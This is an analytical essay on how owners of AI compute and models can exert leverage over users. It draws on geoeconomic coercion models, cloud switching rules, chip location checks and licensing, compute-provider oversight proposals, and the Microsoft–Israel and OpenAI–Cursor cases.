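The figures for two suppliers show that a joint threat can be much greater than the sum of its parts. Losing the main supplier costs the firm $13.5 million, and losing the standby costs nothing while the main one is still working, but losing both costs $100 million. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, give the example of natural gas, where controlling one variety gives a country little power because buyers can switch to another, but a joint threat to withhold every variety is very powerful. Joining threats matters much less when a user needs both supplies. A data centre without electricity is useless even if it keeps its chips, so threatening to take away both is no worse than threatening to take away one.

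Their formal model gives a different reason for joining threats, which depends on trust between buyers and sellers. It works in four steps.

1. A firm orders goods from several suppliers, who deliver before it pays. The firm can then pay or keep the goods without paying, in which case the supplier recovers only part of the bill. A supplier that the firm has cheated never deals with it again.
2. The supplier knows this, so it accepts only orders on which the firm would rather pay than cheat. If θ is the share of the bill that the supplier couldn't recover, then θ times the bill must be no more than the value to the firm of future dealings with that supplier.
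3. A powerful country, which they call a hegemon, offers to link suppliers, so that a firm that cheats one loses them all. Cheating now costs the firm more, so suppliers can trust it with larger orders, which usually makes it better off.
4. The hegemon asks for something in return. The firm accepts if it is at least as well off with the whole deal as without it. Clayton and colleagues call this the participation constraint, and the most the hegemon can ask for is the gain from linking the suppliers.

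Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm wants a loan of $8 million that no court would make it repay. Its future dealings with the lender are worth only $5 million to it, so the lender refuses. The firm also buys machinery, paying in advance, from a manufacturer in the lender's country, and those dealings are worth $20 million to it. If the manufacturer promises to stop dealing with the firm after a default, defaulting would cost the firm $25 million, so the lender can safely lend. If the loan makes the firm $3 million better off, the country that arranged the promise can ask for up to $3 million in return, perhaps as a higher interest rate or as lobbying for a policy it wants.

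Clayton and colleagues apply their model to China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines official loans with Chinese goods and construction. A government that defaults on the loans risks losing the goods as well, so it can borrow more, and China can ask for political concessions such as not recognising Taiwan. They also prove that a hegemon does at least as well by joining every threat it can as by leaving some out.

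The result doesn't transfer directly to a compute owner who threatens to cut off a user. In the main version of the model, a firm that refuses the hegemon's offer goes back to dealing with its suppliers separately. In a supplement, and more fully in their other papers, Clayton and colleagues consider a hegemon that also cuts off firms that refuse. The formula C ≤ p(V − O) describes this kind of threat, which makes refusal worse without making compliance any better.

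### Pressing firms or pressing their government

A joint threat can also combine the losses of several users. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes a hegemon that can threaten a small country's firms one by one, or threaten its government with the loss of supplies to all of them.

Suppose the United States wants a country's second-largest industry to give up equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The equipment earns the industry $12 million a year, and losing American supplies would cost it only $5 million, so it refuses. The country's largest industry uses no Huawei equipment but would lose $30 million without American supplies. If the United States threatens the government with cutting off both industries, the country stands to lose $35 million, so the government makes the second industry give up the equipment.

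Pressing firms separately has a different advantage, because equipment of this kind is more useful when more firms use it. Suppose it would be worth only $4 million to the industry if each firm expected the others to have given it up. A threat worth $5 million would then be enough to make the firms give it up, because each firm ignores the harm that its departure does to the others, which a government would take into account. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, the hegemon prefers to press firms when this effect is strong, and the government when the firms it wants to influence have little to lose from a cut-off.

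A cloud company could similarly tell each of its customers to stop using a rival's programming tools. Each customer would weigh the demand against its own losses, and each one that gave in would leave the tools with fewer users and less reason for anyone to maintain them.

### Market share and leverage

To estimate what a country would lose without its supplies, Clayton and colleagues use a standard model of production in which firms can partly replace one input with another. The loss from a threat to stop selling is:

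**loss = β / (σ − 1) × log(1 / (1 − Ω))**

Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to the goods under threat. σ measures how easily producers can substitute other goods. β, between 0 and 1, measures how closely a producer's output keeps pace when it increases all its inputs. The loss is in logarithms, so a loss of 0.6 means output falls to e^−0.6, or about 55%, of its former level.

With the illustrative values β = 0.8 and σ = 5, losing goods that make up 95% of spending cuts output by 45%. The cut is 32% at an 85% share, 13% at 50%, and 2% at 10%. A second source that reduces the share from 95% to 85% therefore protects about 13% of output, while one that reduces it from 50% to 40% protects about 3%. The results are very sensitive to σ. With σ = 2, the cut is 91% at a 95% share and 78% at an 85% share, so the second source still protects about 13% of output, but the country is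 left with less than a quarter of its original output. If σ is 1 or less, production stops when any input is missing, even one that accounts for a tiny share of spending.

Clayton and colleagues argue that a medium-sized country can resist much of a dominant supplier's pressure if a rival has even 10% of the market. They estimate that the United States and its allies provide 80–90% or more of financial services in many countries. They conclude that a Chinese alternative would reduce American power more by growing from 1% to 10% of the market than by any later growth of the same size.

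The first problem with applying this to compute is capacity. A bank that moves its payments to a smaller network adds a few messages to it, but a developer that changes clouds needs a very large number of idle machines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using nearly a tenth of the world's AI compute in late 2025. A provider with a tenth of the world's compute would have to give OpenAI most of its machines, and so drop most of its existing customers. A firm that only calls a model over a network needs far less, so a small second provider could well be enough.

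The other problem is that the formula compares the country before and after it has adjusted, so it leaves out losses during the adjustment. Clayton and colleagues allow producers to choose their remaining inputs again after a cut-off. In the worked example, the formula would include the $10 million a year that the firm loses by using a worse model, but not the three months in which the firm has nothing to sell, which account for most of the damage.

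### Why targets prepare in advance

A user that expects threats can reduce its potential losses in advance. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this in three stages. Governments first choose policies for their own industries, such as subsidies for domestic suppliers. A hegemon then threatens to cut off foreign firms that refuse its demands. Finally, the firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

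In the last stage of the model, a firm accepts any demand that leaves it no worse off than refusing, so the hegemon takes all of V − O and the firm keeps only its outside option, O. When governments choose their policies earlier in the model, they therefore ignore how much their firms could earn with the hegemon's services (V) and try to make the outside option as good as possible.

Under the worked example's assumptions, the firm would keep $62.5 million with one supplier and $86.5 million with two. The second supplier is therefore worth up to $24 million a year to the firm, even if the firm never uses it. With only one supplier, the firm would prefer its own system earning $70 million to a rented one earning $100 million, because nobody could threaten to take its own system away.

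The simplest version of the model covers financial services, which are more useful when more firms use the same ones. In it, every other country bans its firms from using the hegemon's services and subsidises a domestic alternative, and all countries, including the hegemon, end up worse off than if there had been no threats. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark. In their general version, countries tend to separate, but not completely.

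A hegemon can gain more by limiting its demands. If the provider in the example could make a binding promise to take no more than $20 million a year, the firm would keep $80 million, more than the $70 million it could earn alone. The firm would stay, and the provider would get $20 million instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues think this logic helps explain why the United States supported international rules that restricted its own power. A cloud company could make such a promise in a long contract.

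The owner can also try to weaken users' outside option. In the model, the hegemon asks foreign firms to use fewer domestic alternatives. A hegemon can also subsidise its own producers to make their goods cheap abroad. Cloud companies similarly give start-ups free credits and offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. These offers are attractive for ordinary commercial reasons, so they aren't evidence that anyone plans to make threats, but a start-up that builds its whole product with free credits on one cloud will find it harder to leave.

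### What a company can do and what only a state can do

The basic condition for compliance is the same whether a company or a state makes the threat. A customer threatened with losing access to a cloud provider will compare that loss with the burden of obeying. The provider can also pressure its customers one at a time, as a dominant state pressures foreign firms.

A company can threaten to withdraw several products together, but only products it sells. Microsoft sells cloud computing, office software and access to other companies' models, so a customer that uses it for all three could lose all three at once. But Microsoft can't make Amazon refuse the same customer. If the two companies agreed to refuse a customer, they would probably break competition law in the United States and Europe.

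A government can give orders to all the companies in its territory, and can sometimes enlist foreign ones. The United States, for example, regularly presses SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, to join its financial sanctions. The case in the table where both suppliers act together is therefore mostly a threat from states. Accounts with two American cloud providers protect a firm in a dispute with either company, but do little against the American government.

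The part of the model in which the hegemon makes promises trustworthy also fits states better than companies. Courts enforce companies' contracts, so companies rarely need a third party to guarantee that they will pay for what they order. Governments that borrow from each other have no court to enforce repayment. A provider's customers can gain from a bundle of services for other reasons, such as a single bill and software that works together, but withholding the bundle then only denies them a discount.

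A state or a company can avoid the participation constraint by buying the target. Clayton and colleagues point out that a country with a controlling stake in a foreign firm can direct it without threatening it. A cloud company that acquired one of its tenants could do the same. A minority stake may bring influence and information without the right to give orders.

Targets also differ in how they can reduce their dependence on a provider. A government can subsidise domestic data centres or ban foreign services from its own offices. A firm that fears its provider can only spend its own money on an alternative supplier, and it has no reason to consider that this supplier would also help other firms resist.

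### How hard it is to leave a cloud provider

The best evidence on how often customers leave comes from Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, and that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of what British customers spent on cloud infrastructure. The obstacles it identified included technical differences between clouds and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. The investigators recommended that the CMA consider early in 2026 whether to investigate the two companies under a law that allows it to set rules of conduct for the most powerful technology firms.

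The switching rate is very low, but it doesn't measure how much a cut-off would hurt customers. Customers may stay because they are satisfied, and a company can leave its old systems where they are and put new ones on another cloud. The figure covers every kind of cloud customer, and a company that stores payroll records would face different problems from one that trains models. The low rate suggests that few customers have recent practice at moving, which would probably make an emergency move slower.

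Egress fees are easier to measure, but they matter less than is often assumed. At nine cents a gigabyte, around the top of the large providers' published rates, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out costs $90,000, a small sum compared with the $37.5 million in the worked example. In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped charging customers who were moving all their data out. They continued to charge for routine transfers, such as the daily copying a customer does to keep a second supplier up to date.

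The European Union went further with its Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025. Providers can't require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and it must keep the service running in the meantime. Until January 2027, providers can charge no more for the move than it costs them, and after that they can't charge for it. Providers of basic infrastructure must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from its new provider.

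In the worked example, a move on these terms would cost the firm about $12.5 million instead of $37.5 million, because it could rebuild its product while the old one was still running. But the switching rules are for customers who choose to leave, and give little help to one whose provider has just shut it out. They also help a firm that rents machines more than one that calls someone else's model, because only the firm renting machines can take the model with it.

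### Whether dependence lasts

Critics can reasonably argue that any leverage from owning compute is temporary, because users who feel threatened will find other suppliers. There is good evidence that firms and governments under threat try to find alternatives. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse what companies told investors about tariffs, sanctions and export controls, and found that Chinese firms responded to American controls on semiconductors by spending more on domestic research. Clayton and colleagues also describe how Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after the sanctions that followed its invasion of Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

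The Russian case is weaker evidence than it looks, because China and India kept buying Russian oil and gas, which also kept money coming in. Russia had eight years to prepare, which shows that diversification can be slow. If users of AI compute took that long to become independent of its owner, the owner could make demands throughout those years.

How quickly a firm can switch to another compute supplier depends first on whether suitable machines are available. A firm that needs a few hundred chips can usually rent them elsewhere, but a developer that needs 100,000 connected chips may have to wait for a new data centre. Software can also delay the switch. Programs written for Nvidia's chips need work before they run well on Google's TPUs, and a product that depends on the behaviour of one model needs testing before it can use another. An open-weight model that the firm has already tested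 would shorten the delay.

Cost also limits the use of second suppliers. In the worked example, a second supplier reduces the firm's possible loss by $24 million. If the firm thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that its provider will make a demand of that size, the protection is worth about $2.4 million a year. If it costs $4 million a year, the firm will sensibly go without and will still be dependent if the demand comes. A firm that considers the chance negligible won't look for a second supplier at all.

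Users can also diversify without becoming much more independent. A firm might call the same developer's model through two clouds, or use two clouds that rent machines from the same data-centre company. The developer or the data-centre company could then end both services with one decision.

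## Selling, renting and remote access

An owner's ability to shut a user out and see what the user does depends on what the owner keeps after the deal. A company that sells a server can no longer switch it off. If it rents the server out, it can end the rental. If it keeps the server and the model and only answers requests over a network, it can stop answering and can also read the requests.

| | A chip sold | A chip rented | A model served over a network |
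|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can withdraw | Repairs, software updates and later sales | The machine, and any files the customer keeps on it | The model |
| What it can see | Very little after delivery | The payer, the number of chips, the hours, the power and the traffic | Each request and each answer |
| What it can limit | Only what the buyer agreed to in the contract | Chip types, quantities and locations | Users, topics, volume and features |
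| What it can change later | Software, if the buyer installs the update | Price and terms at renewal | The model's behaviour, for everyone at once |

Suppliers can depart from these ordinary commercial arrangements. For example, a model provider can promise to delete its customers' requests, and a manufacturer can design devices that it can still access remotely after selling them.

### What Amazon could do to a book it had sold

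In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from its customers' Kindles and refunded the price, after finding out that the company selling these editions through its shop didn't have the American rights. Amazon also withdrew the editions from sale. A bookshop could have stopped selling pirated paperbacks, but it couldn't have removed the copies it had already sold from its customers' homes.

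Amazon could delete books that customers had already bought because Kindles connected to its servers over a mobile network to collect new purchases, and Amazon could send the instruction to delete over the same connection. Its licence terms promised customers a permanent copy, which seemed to rule out such deletions. Readers who had kept the wireless connection switched off would still have had their copies.

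Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised and called the decision stupid. A student sued after losing the text that his notes on the novel referred to. In the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete books from American customers' Kindles except in certain cases, such as when the customer agreed or a court ordered it. The promise limited Amazon's discretion, but Amazon could still delete books, and a court could now order it to.

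### Locks in chips

Nvidia doesn't normally have a connection of this kind to the data-centre chips it sells. Some American legislators and researchers want chips to have one, mainly so that the government can tell whether buyers have smuggled them into China. The simplest proposal is a location check, which measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
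2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, which the manufacturer stored in it, and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied.
3. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes three milliseconds for the round trip came from at most 300 kilometres away.

Suppose a Malaysian company declares that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur but has secretly sent one to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. That chip would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur over fibre. The company could delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip can't seem closer than it is. The company could still cheat by extracting the chip's key and putting it in a device in Kuala Lumpur. On a slow network, the test would also be inconclusive for some chips that are in Kuala Lumpur.

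A location check only shows the manufacturer or the government where a chip is, and disabling the chip would take another mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) describes one called offline licensing. The chip runs only while it has a valid licence, a signed message that permits a certain amount of use, and its owner has to keep obtaining new ones. If the issuer stops sending them, the chip stops working. Disconnecting the chip from the network, which would have let a Kindle owner keep a book, would only make the licence run out.

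The licence issuer would have some of the control that normally comes with ownership. The buyer would have title to the machine and could decide what to run on it, whom to serve and when to sell it, but the issuer could stop the buyer from using it. If the buyer were a cloud company, the issuer could also cut off that company's customers, who might not know the licences existed.

Location checks are much closer to use than remote disabling. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, and that customers could choose whether to install it. Smugglers wouldn't install it, so it falls short of a lock. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers found that many of the parts needed for stronger controls already exist in commercial chips. They thought these parts needed a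 lot of hardening before anyone relied on them against an adversary, who might have years of physical access to the chip. New locks also wouldn't affect chips already sold without them.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House the same month. As introduced, the bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The Commerce and Defense Departments would also study further chip security mechanisms. The introduced text did not require a remote off switch.

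China objected before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, had a backdoor. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking and experts' claims that remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches would help hackers. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, which the American government promoted in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while keeping spare keys for itself. That plan failed after researchers found flaws in the chip.

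Reber has a commercial interest in saying this, as does a Chinese government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips, but both objections have some force. An attacker who stole the licence issuer's signing key could perhaps disable a large number of data centres, and a buyer who expects a cut-off has a reason to buy elsewhere. If Chinese companies respond to locks by buying from Huawei, the locks won't control them. Locks are more likely to give the United States leverage over countries with no chip industry of their own, whose companies may accept locked chips because they would otherwise have far fewer.

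### Renting instead of selling to foreign companies

Renting chips out instead of selling them is another way to keep control over their use. If an American company sells 10,000 chips to a developer abroad, the American government can block the export but has little say afterwards. If the company instead rents out the chips from its own data centres, it can end the rental whenever the contract and the law allow. It can also refuse a particular customer, or allow small projects but not large ones.

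*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes compute providers as a more precise and adaptable point of regulatory control than export bans on chips, because a provider can change a customer's access after granting it. An export ban has to treat a chip for a hospital and one for a weapons laboratory alike, unless the exporter can tell in advance who will use it.

The power to end a rental gives a compute owner the most control over a developer in the middle of a training run. After the run ends, the developer can download the weights and run them elsewhere, so losing the rental only means finding other machines for inference. An owner that waits to see whether the finished model is dangerous may therefore be too late to stop the developer from using it.

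Renting can also weaken the policy it is meant to support. A foreign developer who can't legally import advanced chips may be able to rent them over a network, and a provider who doesn't check its customers won't notice. Heim and colleagues themselves worry that developers will move to countries with less oversight. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced an interim rule intended to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News in *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

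Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for selling chips abroad. He says that foreign developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will stay dependent on American technology, while those who can't buy them will help a competitor grow. He may be right about dependence in the long run, but this is a different kind of influence from the control that comes with renting. An owner who rents out chips can threaten to cut off access on a particular day, which nobody can do with programmers' habits.

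### The four roles of a compute provider

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, as they already use airlines and banks. An airline keeps records of its passengers, checks their identity and denies boarding to some of them. Heim and colleagues think a compute provider could do similar work in four roles.

As a **securer**, the provider uses guards, locked buildings and software to protect its customers' models and data from theft. Large providers already spend heavily on this, and Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could set minimum standards, as the United States does for health and defence data. Customers still have to protect their own accounts and programs, because a provider's defences won't help a developer whose staff give away their passwords.

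As a **record keeper**, the provider stores information about who used how much compute. Providers already keep much of this for billing and capacity planning. Governments could use it to track the growth of AI and to trace who was responsible after an accident.

As a verifier, the provider checks facts about customers and their work, such as whether a developer has trained a model large enough to require reporting or holds any licence the law requires.

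As an **enforcer**, the provider restricts access. It might refuse to run an unlicensed model or shut down an AI system that is spreading from computer to computer.

The proposal covers customers only if they use enough compute to build or run the most advanced models. It also covers companies that train models on their own machines, so that a developer can't avoid scrutiny by calling its own use internal. Heim and colleagues don't claim to offer a finished policy, and they say the international side in particular needs more legal work.

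The proposal is meant to serve regulators, but the same abilities can serve the provider. Heim and colleagues note that data-centre operators can enforce their own terms of service as well as a government's rules. Record keeping and verification help satisfy the observation premise, and enforcement means excluding customers. If a regulator chooses which customers to refuse, the provider has a new duty and less discretion. If the regulator requires only the records and the checks, the provider still makes that choice and has better tools for enforcing whatever conditions it likes.

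### What a landlord can work out

A provider that bills by the chip-hour knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, which is enough to put an upper limit on the size of a training run. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 90 days, the most it can do is:

**10,000 chips × 10^15 per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 calculations**

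President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations for most models. This customer can't have reached it on these machines, and the provider can tell this without looking at any of the customer's files. In practice the customer would get much less than the chips' theoretical maximum. But the customer might have trained the same model partly on another provider's machines, so one provider's records can't show whether the model reached the threshold.

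Network traffic gives clues about the type of work. In training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results to update the same weights, which produces heavy, regular traffic inside the data centre and comparatively little outside it. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and the traffic from outside rises and falls with users' waking hours. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use such data to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. They list evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer could add pointless traffic to disguise its work.

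The provider can't tell what the work is for, because training a model to design medicines may take the same number of chips for the same number of weeks, with much the same network traffic, as training one to design poisons. Heim and colleagues say that without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't verify things such as what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

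A company that rents out compute can enforce some conditions on its customers much more easily than others. It can enforce a ban on training runs above a certain size, or a rule that the work must stay in one country. To enforce a condition on what the work is for, it would have to rely on the customer's honesty or a leak. A cloud company that develops its own models could also learn from usage records when a rival renting its compute had started a large training run, even if it knew nothing about the model.

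A customer can also limit what its cloud provider sees. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes the protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer. Customers can encrypt their stored files and keep the keys themselves, which prevents the provider from reading them. A chip normally has to decrypt data before working on it, so all three companies also sell confidential computing, which processes the data in an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's staff can't look into.

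Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing could eventually help with verification too. The hardware might prove a particular fact about a training run, such as which safety test the developer ran, while keeping everything else secret. They say this still needs research, and it would only work for facts defined precisely beforehand.

### Checking who the customer is

Withdrawing access from a customer achieves little if the customer can open a new account under another name. Banks deal with this through "know your customer" rules, which require them to identify their clients. Biden's order required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help in cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024. Lu explains that a provider would have had to report the training run with the customer's name, address, means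 of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

To follow a rule about foreigners, a provider has to check all its customers to find out which are foreign. A provider that has no such check may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers, but only those using as much compute as the most advanced models need. Checking these customers should be fairly easy, because very few organisations can pay for 10,000 chips for three months, and a deal of that size usually involves lawyers and salespeople. A customer could still rent through a shell company or a reseller. Smaller customers are harder to identify and much more numerous, and one that splits its work among many small accounts may look like many unconnected customers.

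### The civil-liberties objection

Lu argues that compute monitoring could revive an old dispute about whether governments may force technology companies to build ways around encryption. The 2024 draft rule applied to models capable of helping someone carry out cyberattacks, and it left the Secretary of Commerce to determine which models those were. Lu points out that a provider can't tell a model's capabilities from the number of chips, so it might have had to examine its customers' data to comply.

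Lu's first argument concerns the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches by the government. Courts have often held that people lose this protection for information they give to a third party, such as the numbers they dial through a telephone company. Lu thinks this reasoning may apply to records of compute use, which the provider needs to run its business, but is much weaker for files that a customer has encrypted, because the customer has tried to keep them private even from the provider. A general clause in the terms of service may not count as consent to a search.

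Lu also relies on the First Amendment. American courts have treated computer code as expression in some cases, and the government usually can't force people to express something. She argues that an order to write decryption software would compel a provider to speak, perhaps against its own promises to customers. This protects the provider's freedom and only indirectly the customer's privacy, so a provider that was willing to write the software would have no grounds to object.

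Lu accepts that governments can probably require providers to report objective measurements, such as processing power and the length of a training run, but she objects to subjective judgments about a model and to access to its contents. Heim and colleagues mostly ask for the kind of information she would allow, which answers much of the objection. They add that they are interested in a few large companies, whose business data gets less legal protection than personal data. But the permitted measurements can't reveal what a model is for, which is what the government most wants to know.

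The Fourth Amendment also restrains the government much more than it restrains an owner. A provider that reads unencrypted files for its own reasons isn't conducting a government search, although Lu notes that a court could treat it as the government's agent if it had no independent reason to look. An owner who wants to control its tenants is therefore limited mainly by its contracts, privacy law and its customers' encryption.

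### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft had to rely on press reports to learn how one of its customers was using its cloud, Azure. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. A review that Microsoft announced in May had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) responded by hiring the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a formal review, and said that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

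On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith asserted the company's discretion in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, writing that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". The review was still under way but had already found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account. That evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

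Microsoft never looked at the recordings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) explains that the review, which ended in June 2026, used only the company's own business records, and that Microsoft cited customer privacy as the reason. The records could confirm how much storage the ministry was using and where, but not what it was storing, because an ordinary archive of the same size might have produced the same bills. Information about the contents had to come from the journalists' sources.

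People inside the company may have known more than was in its records. The Decoder also cites a report in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The head of the subsidiary left in May 2026. Microsoft's new measures include an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and stricter reviews before it signs contracts with security agencies. Both let Microsoft learn about customers from people instead of from customers' files, which it has promised not to read.

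The cut-off shows that a provider can withdraw particular services from one part of a large customer and continue to serve the rest. There is much less evidence that losing the services changed the unit's conduct. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. In May 2026, JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* cited a *Globes* report that some Israeli defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google, but it didn't specify whether the recordings had moved too. Microsoft had stopped taking part in a practice it objected to, as many of its critics had asked, but a customer with two other large clouds to choose from had little reason to give up the practice.

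### Keeping the weights and serving the model

A developer learns far more about its customers if it runs the model for them. Toby Shevlane named this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022), which compares it with publishing a model's weights. Under structured access, the developer uses technical means, and often rules and approvals, to control how people interact with its model. It typically keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets users send requests over a network.

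Shevlane wanted to prevent harm while letting people use the model for good purposes. Someone who downloads a model can run it in private and retrain it to remove any safeguards, and nobody can take the file back. A user who only sends requests can't do these things, and the developer can add a new restriction when it discovers a new kind of misuse. When OpenAI first offered its language model GPT-3 in 2020, for example, companies had to get its approval before launching products that used it.

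A developer can give different users different kinds of access. It could offer the public a chat window and let a safety researcher study the model's internal workings under a special agreement. It can also charge customers different prices or switch off features for some of them. Because the developer sets these terms and can later revise them, a system designed to prevent misuse also gives it most of what it would need to control users in other ways.

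Requests sent to a hosted model often reveal their purpose. When a company rents chips to train a model for reviewing employment contracts, the chips' owner sees how many chips it uses and its pattern of traffic. If the company instead sends the contracts to somebody else's model, the text passes through the provider's machines, where software can search it for forbidden subjects. The provider can then refuse a single request without closing the account, so it can threaten to do either.

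Even a provider that sees its users' requests can't always tell what they are for. A user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, or ask for something ordinary and misuse the answer later. When people use a model through another company's product, the provider may see the requests without knowing who wrote them. Some business customers also negotiate contracts under which the provider doesn't keep their requests, so it can't search them later for patterns.

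Remote access also gives the customer less protection against changes to the model. A customer who calls a model over a network has to accept the new version when the provider retires the old one, whereas a tenant who holds its own weights can keep using the same model for as long as it can find machines to run it.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a program for writing code with the help of AI, offers its users models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day.

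In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because of the conduct of other companies owned by Elon Musk. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The violation was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI cited Musk's court testimony as evidence of the violation, although xAI would have obtained those outputs from OpenAI's own service.

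The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and kept its existing models available in the meantime. But it said it would not supply Cursor with new ones, including Astra, its most advanced model, which it began releasing in September.

The immediate threat to Cursor was small. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served five per cent of Cursor's customers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) gives the figure as five per cent of requests to models, not of customers. Truell had a reason to make the loss sound small, but his customers could also choose other suppliers' models. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that his company would keep increasing the compute for its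 models in Cursor.

According to Tom's Guide, developers who preferred OpenAI's models could still have used them by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paying OpenAI directly, although some features, such as automatic code completion, wouldn't have worked this way. They could also have installed OpenAI's own coding tool inside Cursor. OpenAI was planning to cut off a reseller it distrusted while keeping the reseller's customers, which it could do because it was already running the models itself.

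On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI set no new deadline. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November. On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the product and added Astra and other models from the same family.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the agreement strengthened the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI also credited unspecified technical progress by the two companies' teams. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

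It is unclear whether the threat worked. OpenAI had complained about the use of its technology and then obtained stronger terms on that use, which would be conditions on conduct and not just a higher price. But nobody outside the two companies knows how much SpaceX conceded, and OpenAI had its own reasons to settle. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would become a tenant of its data centres, as Anthropic already had. Neither company has confirmed this.

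Withholding future models may have mattered more than the November deadline. Losing its existing models would have affected about a twentieth of Cursor's business, and those users had alternatives. Without Astra, Cursor would have fallen further behind any competitor that could offer it, and SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for the company. A model supplier can apply this kind of pressure by withholding new models, even if the customer keeps its old ones. If a chip maker stops selling to its customers, they can at least run each other's newest models on the chips they already bought.

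## Copying of models, data and know-how

OpenAI could withhold Astra from Cursor because it held the only copies of Astra's weights. With its own copy, Cursor could have run the model on any suitable machines. Weights are a file, so another copy takes little more than disk space, and a thousand firms can use copies of the same model at once without leaving less for one another. Customers can't escape dependence on a chip owner this way, because a second chip takes as much silicon and memory as the first, and a chip that is busy with one customer's job can't do another's.

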